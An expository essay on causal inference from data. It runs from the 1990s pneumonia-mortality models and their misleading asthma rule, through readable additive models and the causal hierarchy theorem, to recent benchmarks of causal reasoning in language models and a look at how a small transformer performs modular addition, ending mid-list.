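*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Each record contained 46 facts available around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. About 11 per cent of the patients died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The neural network was small, with eight hidden units and about 600 weights. Another method was logistic regression, which adds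 up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, like a network without hidden units.

Each model selected the patients it predicted were most likely to survive, and the researchers counted how many of them had died. When each model selected about 30 per cent of the patients, fewer than 1.5 per cent of those selected had died. For selections of between 10 and 60 per cent, the models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues estimated that showing a reliable difference from logistic regression would take at least 27,000 patients, and over two million for some models.

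The network had a clearer lead in a second set of records, which included patients treated at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, trained models on 1,601 patients and tested them on 686. The models predicted death within 30 days, severe complications or certain emergencies that required intensive care. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who had such an outcome than for one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

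Their best network was the most accurate model, scoring 0.863, while logistic regression scored only 0.774. However, logistic regression had scored 0.828 when they trained it on 1,200 patients, and they suspected that their method of choosing variables had made the final version worse. A program that learned written rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network.

### The rule about asthma

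*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how the rule learner used data from the 14,199 hospital patients. It searched the training records for reliable rules, such as one that puts patients at low risk if they are under 23 and have enough oxygen in their blood. A second program then chose a set of rules, taking into account that some mistakes are worse than others.

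When the researchers penalised calling a patient who died "low risk" 30 times as heavily as calling a survivor "high risk", the rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients at low risk. Fifteen of those died, about the 1 per cent that the project's doctors were willing to accept. The rules classified only 45 per cent of all patients correctly. Calling everyone low risk would have been right 90 per cent of the time, but it would not have separated high-risk patients from the rest.

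One of the rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The 1995 paper lists asthma among the inputs but does not print this rule. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural networks, described it in later accounts. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), he recalls asking the project's doctors about it. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and doctors treat them aggressively, sometimes in intensive care. The treatment works so well that they die less often than other patients.

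This explanation was an informed judgement that the project did not test. Every patient in these records was in hospital, so admission alone cannot explain why those with asthma did better than the others. They may have received faster and more intensive treatment, or doctors may have admitted them for milder pneumonia, so that they were less ill to begin with. In either case, a low death rate in hospital does not show that people with asthma would be safe at home.

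The project depended on the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Cooper and colleagues stated this assumption in 1997, and they wanted doctors to test the models in practice before relying on them.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected the network. The researchers were sure it had learned the asthma pattern too, although nobody had examined it to check. They could have dealt with asthma by removing it from the inputs or retraining without asthma patients. They were more worried about patterns they didn't know about. If pregnant women also received especially careful treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death, and nobody would have noticed. They preferred logistic regression, which had also learned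 that asthma lowers risk, because they could find the weight for asthma and change it.

### A readable model with the same pattern

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model. Logistic regression gives each input a single weight, so each extra year of age must change the total by the same amount. An additive model replaces the weight with a curve:

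log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ sets the average risk, and each curve f turns one input into a risk score. Plotting a curve shows exactly what its input contributes. Caruana and colleagues also added terms for ten pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, and could display each term as a coloured map.

For example, an average risk of 10 per cent corresponds to β₀ = −2.197. Being 86 adds about 0.35, for a total of −1.847, or a 13.6 per cent risk if all the other terms are zero. Being under 50 subtracts about 0.27 from β₀, which gives 7.8 per cent.

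The researchers also tested the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table shows the AUC on both problems. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to interpret.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
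| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The comparison includes no new neural network result. But Caruana and colleagues report that the 1990s networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression at predicting pneumonia deaths, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

The curve for asthma again showed a lower risk for patients who had it. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive treatment.

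An expert can correct the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it to show a higher risk. Deleting asthma from the records before training would work less well, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from other inputs, such as wheezing, that are probably more common in people with asthma. Caruana therefore recommends keeping problematic inputs like asthma during training and editing their terms afterwards.

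### How good treatment hides a risk

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that without intensive care, pneumonia kills 20 per cent of patients with asthma and 10 per cent of those without it. Intensive care cuts the risk of death by three quarters, and doctors give it to every patient with asthma and nobody else.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without intensive care | 20% | 10% |
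| Patients who get intensive care | all | none |
| Deaths in the hospital's records | 5% | 10% |
| Deaths if nobody gets intensive care | 20% | 10% |

A model trained on these records will predict a 5 per cent risk of death for patients with asthma, and the prediction will be right as long as doctors keep treating them the same way. If the hospital uses the model to decide who can go home, it will send these patients home first. Among 1,000 of them, deaths would rise from 50 to 200.

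The records are also misleading about intensive care. It cuts the risk of death to a quarter, but seems only to halve it, because 5 per cent of the patients who received it died, compared with 10 per cent of the others. This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor affects two things and produces a misleading association between them. Here the third factor is asthma, which affects both who gets intensive care and who is likely to die.

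Editing the model only partly solves the problem. Setting the asthma term to zero would raise the predicted risk from 5 to 10 per cent, which is still half the true risk of 20 per cent for patients with asthma at home. Nobody could estimate the true risk from these records, because they contain no patient with asthma who went without intensive care. That figure would have to come from medical knowledge or other data.

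Whether the original prediction counts as a mistake depends on how it is used. An insurance company that wants to know how many of its customers will die should use the 5 per cent figure, as Caruana points out, because its customers will get the usual treatment. The hospital needs a different figure because it is thinking of changing that treatment.

### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question, which he calls the ladder of causation. The first level is association, the second is intervention (setting a variable from outside, as an experiment does), and the third is the counterfactual (what would have happened to someone if things had been different). In the usual notation, P(A | B) is the probability of A among cases where B holds, and do(B) means that someone makes B happen.

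- Association: how many patients with asthma die? P(death | asthma) is 5 per cent in the example.
- Intervention: how many would die if the hospital sent them all home? P(death | asthma, do(home)) is 20 per cent.
- Counterfactual: a patient with asthma had intensive care and survived. Would she have died at home? The probability is P(death at home | asthma, intensive care, survived), where "death at home" refers to what would have happened if she had gone home.

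Even a perfect experiment may not answer the third question. Suppose a trial showed that 200 of every 1,000 patients with asthma die if they stay at home and 50 die if they go to intensive care. If intensive care never kills anyone who would have survived at home, it saves 150 people, so 150 of the 950 who survive intensive care, or 15.8 per cent, would have died at home. But the trial would give the same results if the 50 who die in intensive care catch an infection there and would have survived at home. In that case, all 200 who would have died at home survive intensive care, and they make up 21.1 per cent of the 950 survivors.

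### Two causal models for the same records

The invented records also fit a second explanation, in which asthma really does protect people from pneumonia and intensive care makes no difference:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of asthma on the risk at home | raises it from 10% to 20% | lowers it from 10% to 5% |
| Effect of intensive care | cuts the risk to a quarter | none |
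| Recorded deaths with asthma | 5% | 5% |
| Recorded deaths without asthma | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths if patients with asthma go home | 20% | 5% |

No amount of data from this hospital could distinguish the two models, as long as doctors keep giving intensive care to every patient with asthma and to nobody else.

The same problem can occur even when the records include treated and untreated patients of every recorded kind. Suppose half of the patients receive a new drug, and 5 per cent of them die compared with 15 per cent of the others. If doctors chose who received it by tossing a coin, the drug works, and giving it to everyone would reduce deaths from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. But the drug may be useless, and doctors may have given it only to stronger patients, who have a 5 per cent risk with or without it. In that case, giving it to everyone would leave deaths at 10 per cent. If nobody recorded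 how strong the patients were, the records would be the same in both cases.

In 2020, Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every causal model, another model exists that gives exactly the same probabilities at the level of association but different effects for some intervention. Similarly, the results of all possible interventions almost never determine all the counterfactuals. "Almost" here means that exceptions exist, but a causal model picked at random has zero probability of being one.

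The theorem applies to any learner that has only observational data, and it assumes that the learner knows all the observed probabilities exactly. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better network would therefore help. The theorem also applies to symbolic programs, one of which first produced the rule about asthma in the pneumonia project.

Causal knowledge is still possible under the theorem, which concerns all the interventions in a model taken together. Observational data can still determine the effects of some of them if the learner also has correct assumptions about what causes what. In the drug example, knowing that doctors had tossed a coin would be enough. Experiments can also show what an intervention does. The theorem doesn't directly limit a language model, because its training text includes descriptions of experiments and their results.

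Cooper and colleagues were aware of the problem in 1997. Two of their eight methods searched the records for graphs whose arrows can represent causes. They noted that several graphs could fit the data equally well and give the same predictions of deaths, but different predictions of the effects of treatments.

### What can a doctor learn from a readable model?

People often use the asthma story to argue for readable models. The rule and the curve let people see an association, but it was the doctors who could tell whether asthma itself lowered the risk. Caruana and colleagues warn that it is tempting to interpret their curves as causal, and that adding or removing another input may change a curve.

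Their discussion of age shows how easy it is to find an explanation for the shape of a curve. The predicted risk jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86. They suggest the first jump could come from retirement, which changes people's activity and health insurance, and the second could come from doctors treating very old patients differently. But they admit that the second jump may not be real, because the model is less certain at that age.

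Even with a readable model, someone still has to notice that a pattern is wrong. Doctors questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. They would probably have missed a misleading association that matched their expectations.

The model that predicts which patients will return to hospital is also difficult to check because it has more than 4,000 terms. Nobody is likely to read them all, so Caruana and colleagues sort them by how much they affect an individual patient's risk and show the top six for three patients. This can explain a particular prediction fairly well, but it is not a thorough way to find dangerous patterns.

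### Readable models or tested ones

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions whenever they can. She objects to the common alternative of training an opaque model and then explaining it with a second, simpler one. The explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, the simpler model could replace the opaque one. She also argues that readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the records are made up of meaningful items, such as age and test results.

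More recent evidence partly supports her claim about accuracy. In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 sets of tabular data, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But neural networks for tables have also improved. Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in January 2025 that TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables, clearly outperformed well-tuned combinations of decision trees on datasets of up to 10,000 examples. The pneumonia training set, with 9,847 patients, is just under that limit. Since the best readable model of 2015 was only slightly better than the tree methods on those patients, a network like TabPFN might now beat it. Neither study settles the question for medical records, and an average over many datasets is weak evidence about a particular hospital.

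The philosopher Alex John London argued the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine has also adopted treatments that seemed well explained but turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore thinks careful testing matters more than explanation, and an opaque system can be acceptable if it has proved accurate and reliable for a specific task.

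Caruana (2017) takes a stricter view in slides for a talk about readable models. He says that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, would not be safe to use until an expert could understand and edit it.

The pneumonia case does not refute London's argument, because the network had not passed the kind of test he asks for. The researchers had tested how well it predicted outcomes under the treatment patients actually received, but they wanted to use it to change that treatment. This problem remained even with Cooper and colleagues' second set of records, which included patients treated at home. Of the 394 test patients they would have sent home based on their network's predictions, 132 had actually been in hospital. They had to assume that these 132 would have done equally well at home, and their estimate that the network could save American hospitals about $1.5 billion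 a year depended on that assumption.

A randomised trial can test the decision itself. Sending seriously ill patients home at random would be unethical, but researchers can randomly choose which doctors see a model's predictions, as the project's team proposed in 1997. Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors a mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

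A trial like this provides evidence about the effect of using a model, even one that nobody can read. But the trial's main result is an average, and a model could benefit most patients while harming a small group, such as people with asthma. To detect such harm, researchers would need to know which groups to check and have enough patients in each. A readable model can help them choose those groups before the trial begins.

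## Language models tested on questions about cause

A language model, unlike the pneumonia network, learns from text that often states causes outright. For example, the text may say that a drug reduced deaths in a trial, or that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The model can repeat or combine such claims.

Text is an uneven source of causal knowledge. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) describes a 2023 evaluation in which GPT models often identified a causal relation where there was none, possibly because writers mark causes with words like "therefore" but rarely say that two events are unrelated. Qwen models have tended to make the opposite error and answer that a passage contains too little information when it does state the cause.

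### Causal parrots

In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that language models are "causal parrots", which talk about causes without working them out. A model may correctly answer that altitude affects temperature because its training text says so. Text contains a correlation between the words "altitude", "causes" and "temperature", just as hospital records contain a correlation between asthma and survival. A model can learn this correlation like any other, and its causal answers will then be right wherever the text was right.

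This explanation assumes that the training text contained the relevant fact or something close to it. Zečević and colleagues offered it as a conjecture, supported by experiments on models of the time such as GPT-3. If it is right, a model should do badly on questions whose answers could not have appeared in any text, and researchers can test this.

### Learning to experiment by watching

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed in the same year that a learner can pick up a method for finding causes without experimenting during training. They trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert who changed each variable to see its effect, then used the results to reach a goal. Similarly, someone who has watched many people try every switch in a room, then return to the one that worked the lamp, could learn to do the same in a new room.

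Imitating the expert only requires learning an association between the result of an experiment and the expert's next action. But the trained agents could use this association to discover causal links that never occurred in the training data. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model could follow such a strategy in new cases after seeing a few examples, with explanations, in its prompt.

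The result depends on the agents being able to intervene when they are tested, and on training data that contain good demonstrations of experimenting. It doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agents get their causal information from new experiments. But it weakens the parrot argument, since a model that has memorised no facts about a system may still know how to investigate it.

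### What a robust agent must have learned

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. For a perfect agent, the model is exact.

For example, suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet and wins a point if it is right. Let p be the chance that the lawn gets wet if somebody turns on the sprinkler. The agent faces a series of environments, each with a different probability q that somebody turns on the sprinkler. Otherwise, somebody covers the lawn, which keeps it dry. The lawn is then wet with probability q × p, so a perfect agent bets on "wet" once q × p exceeds one half. If it switches its bet at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. An observer can work out p from the agent's bets alone, so the agent must contain that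 information in some form.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent is told how its environment has changed.
- It performs well under a very wide range of changes, including mixtures like the one above.
- Its decisions do not affect the variables that determine whether they were good ones.
- No single decision rule is best in every environment.

A few successes in familiar settings are therefore weak evidence of a causal model. The orbit transformer predicted accurately only for the kind of solar system it had trained on, so it isn't a counterexample to the theorem. The theorem alone doesn't establish that any language model has a causal model, because someone would first have to show that the model is as robust as the theorem requires.

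### Three abilities and two early tests

Tests of causal reasoning can measure quite different abilities:

- Recall means knowing a causal fact from the training text, such as that smoking causes lung cancer.
- Calculation means working out the answer to a question from a causal graph or a set of rules that the question supplies.
- Discovery means finding out from data or experiments what causes what.

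A high score for one of these is weak evidence about the others, and many tests mix them.

Corr2Cause, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues created, tests whether language models can infer causes from correlations. It replaces real variables with letters so that models can't rely on recalled facts. A small item might state that A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B, then ask whether A causes C. The answer is yes, assuming that there are no other variables and that no two effects cancel out exactly. A and B would correlate if C caused both, if A caused C and C caused B, or if B caused C and C caused A. The only remaining possibility is that A and B both cause C.

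Suppose instead that all three variables correlate, but A and C are independent once B is known. A could cause B, which then causes C. C could cause B, which then causes A. Or B could cause both A and C. A causes B only in the first case, so "A causes B" does not follow from these facts.

The original paper tested 17 models on F1, a score that rewards finding the valid conclusions without accepting invalid ones. GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100, and the best model, a version of BART trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 33.4. Random guessing scored 20.4. Models did much better after fine-tuning on the task, but they still failed when the researchers changed the variable names or reworded the questions.

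CLadder, which Jin and colleagues published in 2023, mainly tests calculation. Each question describes a causal graph and gives the probabilities needed for the answer. In a similar problem with invented numbers, half of a hospital's patients have large kidney stones. Doctors give a treatment to 80 per cent of these patients and to 20 per cent of patients with small stones.

| Stone size | Recover with treatment | Recover without treatment |
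|---|---|---|
| Large | 60% | 50% |
| Small | 90% | 80% |

The treatment helps patients recover. The question is about an intervention, so stone size has to be weighted as it occurs among all patients, half of whom have large stones. If everyone had the treatment, (60 + 90)/2 = 75 per cent would recover, compared with (50 + 80)/2 = 65 per cent if nobody did. The overall recovery rates make the treatment look harmful because most treated patients have large stones, while most untreated patients have small ones. These rates are 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66 per cent for treated patients and 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 80 = 74 per cent for untreated patients.

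GPT-4 answered 62.0 per cent of CLadder's yes/no questions correctly, and 70.4 per cent when the prompt guided it through the steps of a causal calculation. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. These scores are now historical, since GPT-4 dates from 2023.

### Causes stated in a passage

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, tested newer models on 4,145 short passages, each with one multiple-choice question at each of three levels. In one example, a hospital patient has a blocked artery. The questions are what caused the poor blood supply to his heart, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether finding the blockage at the first examination would have reduced the damage.

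To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers removed every cause-and-effect pair that any of three language models could link without the passage. The table shows accuracy when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| | Finding the cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-Next (Thinking) | 90.4% | 77.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
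| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro was only about 2 points behind people at finding the cause, but 18 points behind on counterfactuals. Adding worked examples to its prompt raised its counterfactual score to 77.5 per cent. Model size also mattered much more at the higher levels. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B both scored about 87 per cent at finding the cause, but 43 and 61 per cent respectively on counterfactuals.

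The first level asks for a cause that the passage states or implies, so it tests reading rather than discovery from data. The drop at the higher levels may have more than one explanation. About half of Gemini 3 Flash's mistakes on counterfactuals were choices that the passage did not support. In those cases, the model may have reasoned badly about causes or relied on general knowledge when the question required it to keep to the text. Zhao and colleagues also note that the passages come mostly from Wikipedia and news, not from the medical or legal records that people might want to use these models on.

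### Similar questions with opposite answers

If a model relies on wording, it should struggle when two similar questions have different answers. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) builds a test from such pairs. In one pair, the first question is whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the second is whether the monsoon season will cause an increase in both. The first answer is no and the second is yes, because the monsoon causes both and neither causes the other. One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set.

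The form of the question doesn't reveal the answer, because other pairs have the opposite answer. More typing practice will improve typing speed during "city budget week", but the budget week will not cause the practice or the improvement.

The only model they tested was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, on 1,000 questions for each of three causal structures.

| Training | Shared cause | Chain of causes | Shared effect |
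|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning steps gradually withdrawn | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models trained on answers alone rely on wording. But a model that simply copied the answer to the matching training question would get every test question wrong, and the models trained on answers alone scored at or above chance. The better results from training on reasoning steps are also hard to interpret. Those steps state the causal structure of the events, so the model had already seen the structure for each test question in the matching training question. Part of the improvement could come from remembering it.

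In another experiment, the researchers put the same irrelevant text before the reasoning steps during training. Average accuracy fell by about 16 points for the model trained on all the steps and by 9 points for the model whose steps they gradually removed. The second model therefore depended less on irrelevant wording, though the wording still affected it.

### Training on causal simulators

Calculation is easier to improve, because a program can generate any number of problems and check the answers. In the paper *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (May 2026) used language models to write small programs in which each variable depends on others according to fixed rules. A program starts with one variable and grows to as many as ten.

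The questions are about interventions and counterfactuals. Counterfactual questions require an extra step of reasoning that questions about interventions don't. Suppose drug A works in exactly those patients who have a certain receptor, and drug B works in exactly those who don't. A patient took drug A and did not improve. Would drug B have worked? The solver first has to infer from the failed treatment that the patient lacks the receptor, and then conclude that drug B would have worked.

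The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by having it attempt many such problems and fine-tuning it on the solutions that reached correct answers. They started with programs of two variables and worked up to eight. All the training programs used meaningless four-letter names, so the model could not rely on medical or everyday knowledge. The table shows accuracy on new programs, with one attempt per question.

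| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The training more than doubled the small model's score on the meaningless programs and helped on medical ones it had never seen. It also improved the model's answers when the medical systems were described in ordinary language. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-7B improved about as much from training on programs it had written as from training on programs written by GPT-5. The weakness therefore comes partly from a lack of practice, at least for this kind of calculation.

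The scores look low partly because the model had to predict every variable in the system, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. The model received the complete rules each time, so the test did not measure whether it could discover the rules of an unfamiliar system.

### Open-ended "what if" questions

Many counterfactual questions have no single correct answer. In August 2026, Wang, Du and colleagues published 220 such questions in *The Illusion of What If*, on subjects from science to history. One is what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. A reasonable answer could discuss slower growth of the mobile internet, other portable devices or different social habits.

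Each answer's final score is the average of two scores. The first is the proportion of causal links in the answer that its own text supports. The second measures how well the answer meets a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms.

| Model | Final score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56.3 |
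| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 |

The most common problem in the weaker answers from every model was a missing or unsupported causal step. The models often named a plausible consequence without explaining how the change would lead to it.

GPT-5.4 graded the answers, which could favour GPT-5.5, a model from the same family. Its final scores correlated well with those of human judges (0.83, compared with 0.94 between the judges). But both GPT-5.4 and the judges scored how well an answer was explained, so a well-argued answer could score highly and be wrong about the world. The main comparison also includes no answers written by people, so it is hard to say how good a score of 65 is.

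In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's answers are consistent, which they can do without knowing the correct answers. The model answers a question, answers it again after a change to the premise, then undoes the change and answers once more. The first and last answers should match. On a set of school mathematics problems, most of the small open models they tested were right more often than they were consistent, which could mean that the models had memorised some answers. However, the first answer is still in the model's input when it writes the last, so a consistent model could simply have copied it.

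### When observations and experiments disagree

A model that has to discover a cause may receive evidence of both kinds, and the two kinds may conflict. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (July 2026) studied such conflicts in small transformers with about 26 million weights. These were trained from scratch on artificial worlds, so they are not the kind of language models people use.

In the test worlds, raising X raises Y, but a hidden third factor pushes them in opposite directions, so high X goes with low Y in observations. Each network received a few records from such a world and had to predict Y after an intervention, which sets X to a chosen value. Some records were observations and others were results of interventions. Each network trained on questions about interventions, with the kind of records shown in its row of the table.

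| Records given to the model | Right direction | Little or no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The numbers are counts out of 50 worlds. Even a perfect learner would get the direction wrong in about 9 per cent of cases because the records are noisy, so the four errors in the last row are no more than expected.

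Networks given both observations and experiments often relied on the observations, even though the experiments were useful evidence. When Xun removed the observations at test time, without further training, the same network gave the right direction in seven of nine worlds. It could evidently use experiments, but the observations interfered. A larger network of 930 million weights had the same problem. It gave the wrong direction in 14 of 44 worlds with mixed records and in 3 of 50 with experiments alone.

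Following the observations is a more reasonable strategy than these results suggest, because the correlation pointed in the right direction in most of the training questions. Xun chose the test worlds because the correlation was misleading there. The networks also learned a bias toward predicting positive effects. Every hidden-factor world in training had a positive effect, and on problems adapted from CLadder the networks nearly always predicted one, even when the true effect was negative. Training with effects in both directions removed this bias in familiar worlds but not on the CLadder problems.

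### Agents that choose their own experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from October, comes closest to testing discovery by the language models people use. It puts an agent in charge of a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and has 15 experiments to find out what went wrong and recommend a repair. The benchmark assigns each control's causal role at random, so knowing about real greenhouses helps little.

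An agent passes if its repair achieves at least 90 per cent of the improvement from the best known repair and it explains the causes well enough. On 54 systems, GPT-6 Astra passed 43 per cent of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 17 per cent, each averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models passed less than 4 per cent of the time.

The researchers also recorded how far each investigation got. The table gives percentages from each model's first run. A "lever" here is a control that acts on the hidden cause.

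| Model | Tested a lever by itself | Also in the helpful direction | Ran a working repair | Recommended one | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The two GPT-6 models nearly always found a relevant control, but often missed the right dose or a second control that had to change with the first. Agents that ran a working repair recommended it 95 per cent of the time, so they had much more trouble obtaining good evidence than acting on it. No model repaired more than 6 per cent of the systems with two independent causes.

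In a second part of the benchmark, the question specifies which causal effect or decision matters. The models ranked very differently on this part. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered up to 90 per cent of the main questions correctly, and GPT-6 Astra at most 77 per cent. A model can therefore be good at answering a causal question that someone else has framed but poor at deciding what to investigate.

Some failures had to do with memory. In the standard test, an agent sees only its latest result and its own notes. Giving GPT-6 Astra the full history of its investigation raised its pass rate from 41 to 56 per cent. The scores also vary by chance. GPT-6.1 Sol's pass rates were 43, 22 and 31 per cent in three runs on the same systems.

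These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the parrot argument, because GPT-6 Astra could not have learned from any text which control to change. They also do not confirm Lampinen's result, because developers now also train such models by letting them act and rewarding success. An agent that almost never repairs a system with two causes is far less robust than Richens and Everitt's theorem requires.

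A simple program found a working repair in about 51 per cent of the systems, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, although the program could not explain the causes well. It ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, but used this ranking only to decide which to try first and relied on experiments for the rest. It also had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory.

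## How networks add numbers

A programmer can write code to add two numbers and take a remainder in one readable line, but a neural network trained on examples of these sums has to find its own method, which it stores in its weights. Benchmarks like ACED record a model's answers and the experiments it chooses, but they cannot show how the model computes them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this by examining a network's weights and activations. They often look for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation.

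Addition is a good test for this kind of work because the right answers are known and, when the numbers are small, a researcher can check the network on every possible input.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. With a modulus of 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 gives 2, the remainder of 9 divided by 7.

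In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. Each number had its own input token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network had a single layer with 512 hidden units and learned a list of 128 numbers to represent each token.

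Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network represents each number *a* as waves:

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113.

These two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once in order, and with k = 14 each number is 14 places further round than the last. To add two numbers, the network has to add their angles. It can do this without calculating any angle, by using two identities from school trigonometry:

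cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7 and k = 1, the number 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the second gives 0.88 + 0.10 = 0.97 (calculated before rounding). The point (−0.22, 0.97) is the position of 2 on the circle.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of the modulus, which happens only at the right answer. Here are the scores for 5 + 4 at two frequencies:

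| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give 2 the highest score, but it leads 1 and 3 by only 0.38. Adding the second frequency increases the lead to 1.60, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer. With a modulus of 113 and one frequency, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, so a little noise could change the result. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

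### Testing the formula against the network

A formula that gives the right answers is not necessarily the one the network uses. Nanda and colleagues therefore compared theirs with the network's internal activity and also used ablation, which means removing part of a network or replacing it with something simpler. They had four kinds of evidence:

- The representations of the input numbers, the attention and the hidden units all followed repeating waves, mostly at the same few frequencies.
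- The weights leading to the output were almost entirely made up of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores.
- For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple combination of waves at a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the unit's activity.
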